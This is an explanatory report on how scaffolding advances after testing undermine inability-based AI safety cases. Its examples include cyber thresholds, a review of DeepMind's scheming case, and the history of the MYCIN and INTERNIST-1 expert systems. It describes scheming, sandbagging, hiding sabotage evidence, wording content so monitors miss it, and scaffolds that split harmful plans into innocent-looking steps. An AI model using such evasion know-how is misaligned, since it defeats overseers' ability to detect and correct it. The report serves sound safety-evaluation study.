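# Scaffolding improvements after evaluation and safety cases based on inability

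## What are scaffolds, capability thresholds and safety cases?

Before release, companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous skills, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a system fails the tests, its developer can argue that it is safe to release because it cannot do serious harm, which researchers call an inability argument. But developers always test a model inside particular software, called a scaffold, and programmers keep improving scaffolds after the tests are over, so a model that failed with an earlier scaffold may succeed with a newer one.

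### Models, systems and agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network act on one another. Training adjusts those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by Yoshua Bengio and dozens of other researchers, distinguishes a model from a system, which joins one or more models to other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

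An agent is a model and a scaffold that together can take a series of actions towards a goal. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. Many engineers call it a harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration that is not the model. Some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that carries out the run. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), this distinction breaks down in practice because the running software keeps rebuilding what the engineers assembled. This report therefore uses "scaffold" for both.

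### One task, with and without a scaffold

A capture-the-flag exercise is a common drill in computer security. A target computer holds a secret string of characters, the flag, and the player has to find and exploit a weakness to read the flag. In a simple example, the target is a small website with a flaw in its login page.

A bare model receives a description of the website and returns one answer. The answer may name the right flaw and include a program to exploit it, but nothing runs the program. If the program has a bug, or the website behaves differently from its description, the model has no chance to correct its answer. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats this as the limiting case of an agent, with one call to the model and no action in the outside world.

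A scaffold can also give the model tools and run it in a loop. Tools are functions that the model can call by name, for example to read and write files, run commands on a computer or search the web. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one scaffold's loop. The scaffold sends the model the conversation so far. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the process; the loop stops when the model gives a final answer. In the login page example, the scaffold runs the faulty program, which crashes and produces an error message. The next call includes that message in the model's input, so the model can correct the mistake in its next program without any change to its weights.

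A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and forty rounds of web pages and error messages may overflow it, so the scaffold has to manage the context. In the loop just described, the scaffold checks the conversation's length after each tool result and replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set limit. The quality of the shorter version matters because a careless summary might drop the password that turned up in round six. Memory is a separate store that lasts from one session to the next, such as a file of the weaknesses that the agent has already ruled out.

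A scaffold can also include planning prompts, which are standing instructions, for example to list the possible weaknesses first and then start with the one that takes the least effort to try. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds across 18 models, count ready-made skills documents as part of the scaffold too. Each document gives guidance for one type of task, such as a few pages on common login flaws.

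A scaffold can also run the whole task many times and keep the best result, or take a majority vote among the answers. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would usually be lower. Repeated attempts suit capture-the-flag tasks well because the target accepts or rejects each flag, so a successful attempt is easy to identify.

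Finally, the scaffold can call other models or more copies of the same model. One copy reads the website's source code while another probes the login page and a third looks for mistakes in the plan. A single model can also check its own plan in a self-critique step.

Not every scaffold has all of these parts. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives four necessary conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, context management, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks on the agent's work. By that definition, planning prompts, repeated attempts and extra models are optional. The limits are easy to overlook, but an agent that has to stop after thirty steps may fail a task it would have finished in fifty.

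### Changing the weights and changing the software

There are thus two ways to improve an agent. A developer can change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on selected data, or anyone with access can leave the weights alone and change the software. Researchers use "post-training enhancement" for any improvement of either sort after a model's initial training. (Developers also use "post-training" more narrowly, for their own rounds of fine-tuning before release.)

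The two differ in cost and in who can make them. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but it requires the weights or a developer willing to do the training. A new scaffold requires a programmer and permission to send text to the model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that an attacker with technical skills could use publicly available tools to build an agent on a company's model, and might achieve more with it than by chatting with the model. A company that keeps its weights private decides who may fine-tune the model but has far less say over what its customers build around it.

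The model and its scaffold are not completely separate. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can train its Claude models inside its own scaffold, Claude Code, and adjust the scaffold to suit them. They suspect that the model and scaffold may improve together in ways outsiders cannot easily copy, but they cannot tell from their data whether this happens.

### From a dangerous skill to a score

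A capability evaluation is a test of what a model or agent can do. Evaluators cannot test dangerous skills directly, for example by letting an AI system attack a real power grid, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe task that stands in for the harmful one.

Goemans and colleagues work through an example that begins with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In their model, a person without expert skills uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They split the method into finding weaknesses and exploiting them, and assign a set of capture-the-flag challenges to each. The agent either captures the flag or does not, so a computer can mark the challenges, and the score can be the share solved.

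A score of 35%, for example, means little unless evaluators know how well a non-expert with only internet search would do on the same challenges, and how well a cybersecurity apprentice, one tier up, would do. The AI system becomes a concern when it raises the non-expert to the apprentice's level. Experiments with human volunteers are the best way to find these baselines, but volunteers lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. Goemans and colleagues regard the shortage of good data as a weakness of the whole approach.

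The score also depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. The most demanding standard in the template includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Testers try these in repeated rounds until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement. Less elicitation may be enough if the likely attacker is unskilled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes one policy that ties the testers' resources to those of the expected attackers. The review credits the policy for this connection but criticizes it for not specifying the resources.

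The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers measured and the performance that better elicitation would show. It can arise because the testers did not try hard enough or, more speculatively, because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or hold a system back. Developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation METR, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies.

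The wording of cyber thresholds varies a great deal between developers. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the resulting harm, so a model reaches it by helping with major cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no cyber threshold.

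OpenAI defines the first of its two routes to Critical in terms of "a tool-augmented model", but doesn't specify which tools.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the threshold for Critical cyber capabilities, so it paused work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests showed Astra does meet the threshold "with the right tools and access" and so requires stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

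A score does not automatically determine a decision. The pass mark on a set of challenges is different from the threshold in the policy, so somebody has to argue that a model below the pass mark is also below the threshold.

### Safety cases

A developer can make that argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A checklist of good practice or a folder of test results would not count as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case must argue for an outcome, and that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. The paper's sketch of a case for an AI system requires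 a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event that kills a thousand people or more.

The main parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and defeaters. Claims are statements about the system, ranging from general ones ("this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk") to specific ones ("it scored below the apprentice baseline on these challenges"). Evidence, such as test reports or expert opinion, directly supports the specific claims, and arguments connect those claims to the general ones. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence. One defeater in the template by Goemans and colleagues is that evaluators cannot see every improvement outsiders make to their agents, since some outsiders have good reason to keep them secret.

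A safety case also covers a limited period of operation, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the deployment window. The paper argues that extending this window should require a fresh assessment. It also sorts the arguments a developer might use into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. In a control argument, the claim is that the system could not do so given the safeguards in place. In a trustworthiness argument, it is that the system could cause great harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts.

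Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four arguments in that order as AI grows more powerful. OpenAI can already no longer rely on the first, inability, for Astra's cyber skills. But inability is still the simplest argument to make, and in 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on it, whether or not they said so.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. They argue that in aerospace, engineering decisions throughout development make a system safe to deploy, and tests are only one step in showing this. AI developers tend to write the safety case at the end, and it amounts to saying that they looked for problems and found none. This seems a fair description of most inability arguments, so it is especially important to know exactly what the developers looked at.

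### One test, many agents

The testers examined one agent, or at best a few. If M is the model and S₀ is the scaffold they used, the test gives the score of M with S₀. But the decision to release M depends on the highest score M would reach with any scaffold that somebody might build during the deployment window. That score can never be lower than the first on the same test, and it can rise without any change to the weights. Because one success with any scaffold is enough to show that M can do a task, a failure with S₀ shows only that this agent did not do it.

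Clymer and colleagues say that a developer's testers will probably not find the best scaffold for any given task, so the developer has to argue that the testers came close enough to what bad actors could achieve. A related worry is about behaviour rather than skill. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a bare model's answers reveal how agents built on it will act. It calls this assumption strong and unsubstantiated, but concedes that the evidence against it is preliminary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites one experiment with 750 tasks in which agent design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

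*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering depend on clear system boundaries and stable designs, while the risks of an AI system change with fine-tuning, scaffolds and the setting where it is used. A customer with access to a model can write a new scaffold without the kind of approval an airline would need to redesign the wings of a certified aircraft, and the developer may never see the scaffold.

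## How does a safety case argue from what a system fails to do?

A system's failures in testing do not by themselves show that it would also fail with scaffolds customers write later, so developers have to add premises about the testers, the tasks and the months after release.

### Six premises

Clymer and colleagues set out the argument in a standard form with six premises. The "red team" is a group of testers who act as attackers.

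1. The red team has worked out how users, or the AI systems themselves, could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the systems.
2. It has designed proxy tasks so that a system unable to do the tasks would also be unable to carry out those plans.
3. The AI systems fail the proxy tasks even after the testers fine-tune them to succeed.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever skill the systems have at the tasks.
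5. The systems will go on failing as they learn, or as people modify them, during the deployment window.
6. The red team is good enough, compared with real users and the AI systems, at finding ways to cause harm.

In one example, an AI system steals the weights of a more powerful system that has harmful goals. It would do this by breaking into the developer's servers over the network. The proxy task is to find weaknesses in a login system when given the relevant information. This is much easier than the whole break-in, so a system that fails it is probably far from being able to steal the weights.

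Testers fine-tune the model because it may fail a task that it could quickly learn. The red team does the proxy tasks itself, trains the model on records of that work and tests the model again. Clymer and colleagues call this the gold standard, but they list several ways it can miss a skill. The model might be able to do the task in a different way from the one the red team demonstrated. The training might go wrong or use too few examples. A very advanced system might resist the training to hide what it can do. Even after fine-tuning, the model still has only the tools, memory and step limit of the testers' scaffold.

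Later scaffolds are therefore a problem for the last two premises. Clymer and colleagues explain how a system that is harmless at release might not stay harmless. If developers keep training a model on its conversations with biology professors, it might work out weapon-making steps it did not know before. People might also modify a model on purpose, and anyone can do so once its weights are public. They also predict more scaffolding advances like chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

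Clymer and colleagues expect testers to miss the best scaffold, so they offer developers two ways to support the argument. A developer can show a margin of safety, meaning that the system is so far from the dangerous skill that likely advances would not close the gap. Or it can monitor how scaffolds progress and withdraw the system if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the weights. Once anyone can download them, the margin has to be wide enough to cover every scaffold anyone ever builds.

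The paper rates inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but weak for very powerful systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous skills the red team was looking for.

### From an attack to a test score

Goemans and colleagues apply this kind of argument to cyberattacks. Their template is a tree that runs from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk down to test results. They first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so for novel attacks they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for revising the case.

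For conventional attacks, the developer looks for the easiest dangerous scenarios, such as a non-expert attacking critical infrastructure. If the system cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones. The developer then replaces the claim about real attacks with a claim about capture-the-flag challenges. This step is sound only if the challenges and the pass mark reflect real attacks. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose challenges that the system does badly on. They also warn that, because skills interact, a total of separate scores may not capture everything the system could do in the real world.

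The last part of the tree concerns the tests. The developer chooses one or more set-ups: an agent working alone, an agent with a person supervising it or giving hints, or volunteers using the system through a chat window. For each set-up, the developer claims that the score stayed below the pass mark and that the testers drew out as much of the system's skill as the risk model requires.

A developer can support the claim about elicitation by giving an independent reviewer the transcripts and a record of what the testers tried. It can also show that the testers followed outside guidelines, such as METR's. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers watch public leaderboards for agents, code-sharing sites and new papers to learn which enhancements people are applying to similar models.

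Even the template's most demanding standard, state-of-the-art elicitation, only requires testers to try the approaches known at the time. Suppose somebody publishes a much better scaffold two months after release. The developer will still have met the standard in full, but the new scaffold may make the system dangerous during the deployment window that the safety case was supposed to cover.

Besides the defeater about secret improvements, the template includes a similar one in which a nation state might fine-tune the model on a private database of software flaws that the testers have never seen. Goemans and colleagues respond to both by proposing a conservative capability threshold, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous. They don't say how conservative it should be.

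They also acknowledge that the template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the six premises that Clymer and colleagues list, and the doubts were independent, the probability that all six hold would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

### Room for later improvements

Buhl and colleagues list improvements after deployment among the open questions about inability arguments. Their sketch of a safety case, which is illustrative and which they don't claim would be sound, includes one way to handle these improvements. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolds and prompts, and for further training that uses over 10% of the computing power spent on pre-training. Once improvements exceed these buffers, the developer must write a new safety case. This approach would require a good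 forecast of how much scaffolds improve in a year, and some way to notice when actual progress had exceeded it.

A buffer matters most when a system is already close to the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short guide to the template by Goemans and colleagues, describes the argument as good for systems with low enough capabilities. But the institute expects confidence to fall as scores approach the threshold, because it then matters more that the tests may not represent the real skill, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may be sandbagging.

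Suppose the pass mark is 50% and two models score 5% and 45%. If the tests understate both models' skill by ten points, the first is still far below the mark and the second is above it. A new scaffold that adds ten points would have the same effect.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, or covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. They argue that a model that fails their tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found it unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

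Phuong and colleagues first argue that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, plus the ability to use that knowledge and look for more. They base the standard for stealth on human employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those few. They then argue that the model lacks at least one of the two skills, which is enough to make it safe if severe harm requires both.

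Eleven tests measure situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues point out that in nine of them, the model has to realise that it cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file. In the other two, it has to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests.

The five stealth tests are more varied. In one, the model has to find an opportunity for sabotage and hide the evidence of what it did. In another, it has to word forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these two, which the reviewers consider the most informative. A third tests whether a model can sway a person's decision without being noticed, and models succeeded between 35% and 56% of the time. The reviewers count this as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, although they think the test measures persuasion more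 than stealth.

Phuong and colleagues identified several defeaters in their own safety case. The tests might be too hard or too specific to be good evidence about real sabotage, and there were few human scores to compare the results with. They also accepted that scaffolds would improve, so the results might understate what the model could do. They still expected the case to hold for the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months.

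### What the outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the logic, looked for ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote arguments that the case might not justify its conclusion.

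The reviewers could not tell which system DeepMind was calling safe. The main claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", but they found nothing to show whether this meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory and tools. They also found nothing on how many copies would run, how much freedom those copies would have, or what DeepMind assumed about future scaffolds.

The reviewers therefore drew up their own description of a deployed system with eleven components, including the scaffold, a memory store, a gateway to tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. They write that DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model. This seems slightly overstated, because by their own account the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer in most of the awareness tests, which requires some kind of scaffold. But the tests mostly covered single sessions, so they would miss anything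 a model learned through memory over many sessions.

This omission matters because a scaffold can supply some of the skill that the model lacks. Its prompts might include details of where the model is running and what it can access, so the model would not need to work this out. A scaffold might also divide a harmful plan into steps that look innocent individually, so that even a model with little stealth avoids detection. Better scaffolds could therefore weaken the case both by raising the model's test scores and by lowering the skill level at which the model becomes dangerous. Barrett and colleagues present this as a gap in the argument and did not measure the effect experimentally.

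They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the particular skills tested, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it would lack the relevant skills in deployment. They gave these verdicts in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. This is a good objection to DeepMind's main claim as worded, that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about scheming, because the CrowdStrike failure was an accident, but it still shows that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage.

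It is also unclear whether this is an inability case. Clymer and colleagues use that term for arguments that hold even without safeguards, but Phuong and colleagues rely on human oversight to explain why a model would need so much stealth. That makes their case at least partly a control argument. The reviewers noticed this at the start but did not pursue it.

Barrett and colleagues found the four-month limit on the case's validity informal and not tied to anything measurable. They wanted DeepMind to say which changes to the model, its scaffold or its use would make the case invalid. This is especially important because the company is trying to improve some of the skills that the model must lack for the case to hold. An agent that understands its surroundings and plans well is more useful to customers, but it may also be better at scheming.

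The published review includes no reply from DeepMind. In the company's defence, the reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or meant it only as research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) suggests that the tests had a limited role in decisions about the next model. DeepMind ran them on Gemini 3 Pro but called the approach nascent and had no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. The model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests.

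Since April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has included a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, tracked levels are for significant but less than severe harm, and a model that reaches one must go through a risk assessment.

### Where developers still rely on inability

Around the start of 2025, Transformer's article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted researcher Buck Shlegeris's prediction that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By the summer of 2026, developers had given up these arguments for some skills but not for others.

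Cybersecurity is the clearest case where inability arguments have failed. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's highest cyber threshold, and Anthropic now relies on safeguards and restricted access. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, so Anthropic offers it only to a few trusted partners.

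For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still uses an inability claim, but only for the most serious threshold. It treats Mythos 5 as having skills relevant to making known types of weapons, but judges that the model falls short of the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic called the conclusion about novel weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

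Claims of inability were stronger for automated AI research. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, because the model's overall score on AI research tasks was well below the level that would trigger an alert.

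Anthropic judges alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match its developer's, on behaviour as well as skill. The company rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low, and noted that the model's covert capabilities gave no reason to be less confident than before. In September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to low, after incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests.

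Google DeepMind still used inability claims across all its main risk domains for Gemini 3 Pro, including cybersecurity. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set of cyber tests, but it solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, an early warning, but not the critical capability level. The company kept safeguards in place as a precaution. The score of zero on the newer set doesn't show how close the model came, because an agent that gets stuck on the last step receives the same score as one that gets stuck on the first. If Gemini 3 Pro nearly finished several challenges, a modestly better scaffold could raise its score a lot.

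Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raises a similar problem. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains on tests of AI research and misalignment but said the model was too inconsistent to reach the thresholds. Inconsistency is a poor reason to rule out a skill when a scaffold can make many attempts and keep the best one, as it often can in AI research. It is a better reason to rule out stealth, because a single failed attempt might alert the people overseeing the model.

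Even when developers use safeguards, they usually still need some claims about inability. For example, the AI Security Institute says that safeguards against misuse are not enough if the system itself is capable of causing harm intentionally. Similarly, when Claude Fable 5's safeguards detect cybersecurity work, they pass the task to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. This handoff protects the public only if Opus 4.8 is unable to do serious harm, even with a better scaffold, or has effective safeguards of its own.

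## How did added tools change what the first expert systems could do?

People were improving AI systems after testing them long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that apply human-written rules or facts to problems in one field. They compared some of these programs with human experts and then kept adding to them for years. Three of them are unusually well documented. MYCIN advised doctors on treating infections, INTERNIST-1 diagnosed diseases across all of internal medicine, and R1 worked out how to assemble computers to customers' orders.

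### An engine and a store of knowledge

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds the rules or facts that experts supply, and an engine, a general program that decides which of them to apply next. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes expert systems as a middle road. Programs that reason from first principles take only small steps towards a solution, which made them too slow for large real-world problems on the computers of the day. Middle-road programs mostly use ready-made tactics, and most of their interesting behaviour comes from the knowledge base.

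Developers could therefore leave the engine alone and still change a great deal about what the system did. They could write more rules, build tools that help experts write rules, give users a better interface, or connect a second program that prepares the input. They could also change the job by asking the system to cover more ground, or less. Several of these changes often came together, so it takes some care to tell which of them produced an improvement. (The engine is not a close counterpart of a language model, because an engine with no rules can do nothing, while a model has already learned a great deal in training.)

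Engines also suit some jobs better than others. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, observes that diagnosis programs usually reason backwards, from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it, and often have to handle uncertainty. Programs that assemble things from parts mostly reason forwards from what they already have and rarely have to handle uncertainty.

### MYCIN and the meningitis test

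Researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN to help doctors choose antibiotics. To find the cause of an infection, its engine looks up the rules that draw conclusions about the cause and checks each rule's conditions. If other rules can settle a condition, the engine tries them; otherwise it prompts the doctor for the answer. For example, a rule might count recent brain surgery as weak evidence that staphylococcus caused a patient's meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain and spinal cord.

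Each rule has a certainty factor, a number that measures how strongly its conditions support its conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, the engine combines them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so factors of 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.58. This procedure is not specific to medicine.

MYCIN first covered bacterial infections of the blood, and its developers added meningitis later. They had trouble interpreting their test of the blood-infection rules because the study was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatments. Yu, Fagan and colleagues designed a better test of the meningitis rules in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

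A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student all prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who wrote them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

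The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN led the best specialist, who scored 62.5%, by two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it was better. But MYCIN was also one of five prescribers that never failed to cover a treatable cause, and the test is good evidence that it performed at the level of specialists on these cases.

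The raters often disagreed, so a score of 65% is less low for an expert than it sounds. For one patient, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Yu and colleagues thought the test's main limitation was its small number of cases, although they had also run MYCIN on several hundred others. They left open whether practising doctors would accept its advice and whether it would improve patients' care. MYCIN also worked from summaries that people had prepared, so the test could not measure how well it would do with what a busy doctor typed in.

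Three of the four reasons given for MYCIN's success concern its knowledge: how detailed it was, the clinical judgement behind it and how often it was updated. In one of the ten cases, the newest recommended treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. The fourth is that the program works systematically and retains every rare disease entered into it.

The original version of MYCIN could not have attempted these cases because it lacked the meningitis rules. The improvement came from new knowledge and a broader task, while the inference engine worked as before. The developers tested the system again whenever they added a new area of infectious disease.

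### TEIRESIAS, EMYCIN and PUFF

Randall Davis, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote another tool for MYCIN, called TEIRESIAS, to help medical experts correct its rules themselves. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, TEIRESIAS took the expert back through the rules behind it until they found a faulty or missing rule. The expert could then type in a new rule in something close to ordinary English. TEIRESIAS compared it with existing rules on the same subject, and if those usually had a condition that the new rule lacked, it suggested adding that condition.

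TEIRESIAS had no effect on MYCIN's advice until somebody used it to change a rule. Any gain in skill would still have come from the expert's knowledge, which the tool made quicker to add. The 1979 test measured MYCIN as it stood, so it cannot show how much, if anything, TEIRESIAS contributed.

The Stanford researchers also removed the medical rules from MYCIN and released the rest as EMYCIN, a general tool for building other expert systems. Wyatt, of University College London, credits EMYCIN's wide availability with encouraging universities and companies to experiment with expert systems in the early 1980s.

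One of the first systems built on it was PUFF, which interprets the results of lung function tests, such as how much air a patient can breathe out and how quickly. Staff at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco worked with the Stanford team on rules that turned these measurements into a diagnosis and an estimate of severity. The hospital's doctors could compare PUFF's reports with their own readings of the same tests.

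MYCIN would have completely failed a test on lung disease in 1979. That result would have been correct for MYCIN, but nobody could have learned from it what the engine could do with different rules. Each system still had only one narrow skill, though, and PUFF could not treat meningitis. The narrowness probably helped PUFF, since laboratory measurements are much easier to enter into a computer than a patient's full history.

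EMYCIN made new systems easier to build because developers did not have to write another engine. They still had to find experts and get the rules from them. MYCIN itself never left research medicine, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history mostly about R1.

Moving an engine from one narrow field to another is also different from broadening a narrow system. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) wrote in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that nobody had successfully adapted a program for a limited field of medicine to more general use. They had instead aimed at the whole of internal medicine from the start.

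### How INTERNIST-1 reached a diagnosis

Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, based his first diagnostic programs on the reasoning of Jack Myers, an eminent physician there. Myers recalled in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that some people nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

By 1982, the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years of work. It held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and laboratory results. For each finding in a profile, the team recorded how strongly it suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. They also rated how important it is to explain each finding in any patient who has it.

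The program uses these ratings to score every disease that might explain the patient's findings. Loss of appetite is so common in other illnesses that it adds only 1 point to the score for alcoholic hepatitis. But a large majority of patients with alcoholic hepatitis have lost their appetite, so the score drops by 15 points if a patient has not. A more specific finding, such as abnormal clumps of protein called Mallory bodies in a liver sample, adds 20 points. A disease loses between 2 and 40 points for each finding it cannot explain, and gains a bonus if it is linked to a diagnosis the program has already made.

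The program then works out which diseases compete with the leader. Two diseases compete if they explain no more findings together than one of them does alone. If the leader is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program accepts it as a diagnosis. If the gap is smaller, the program asks questions, which it chooses based on the gap and the number of close competitors. After each diagnosis, it sets aside the findings it has explained and starts again on the rest, so it can find several diseases in one patient.

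### What INTERNIST-1 could do in 1982

Miller and colleagues tested the program on cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each article, an invited expert discusses a difficult case before the pathologist's findings appear. From 42 cases, the researchers kept the 19 in which the knowledge base included every major diagnosis, and they did not alter the knowledge base during the test. The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

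| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), compared with 65% for the hospital doctors and 81% for the invited experts. That is impressive for a program with such simple scoring rules, but the researchers concluded that it was not reliable enough to use with patients.

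Miller and colleagues thought the other 23 cases would not have been a fair test, because the program cannot diagnose a disease that is missing from its knowledge base. But those cases would be a fair test of how useful the program would be on a hospital ward. Expert systems are often called brittle because they fail abruptly like this when a case falls outside the knowledge people have entered.

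The researchers estimated that INTERNIST-1's knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case involves three diagnoses, the chance that all of them are included is about 0.75³, or 42%. Adding profiles until coverage reached 90% would raise that chance to 73%. A developer could therefore greatly increase the number of cases the system had any chance of solving in full without changing its engine.

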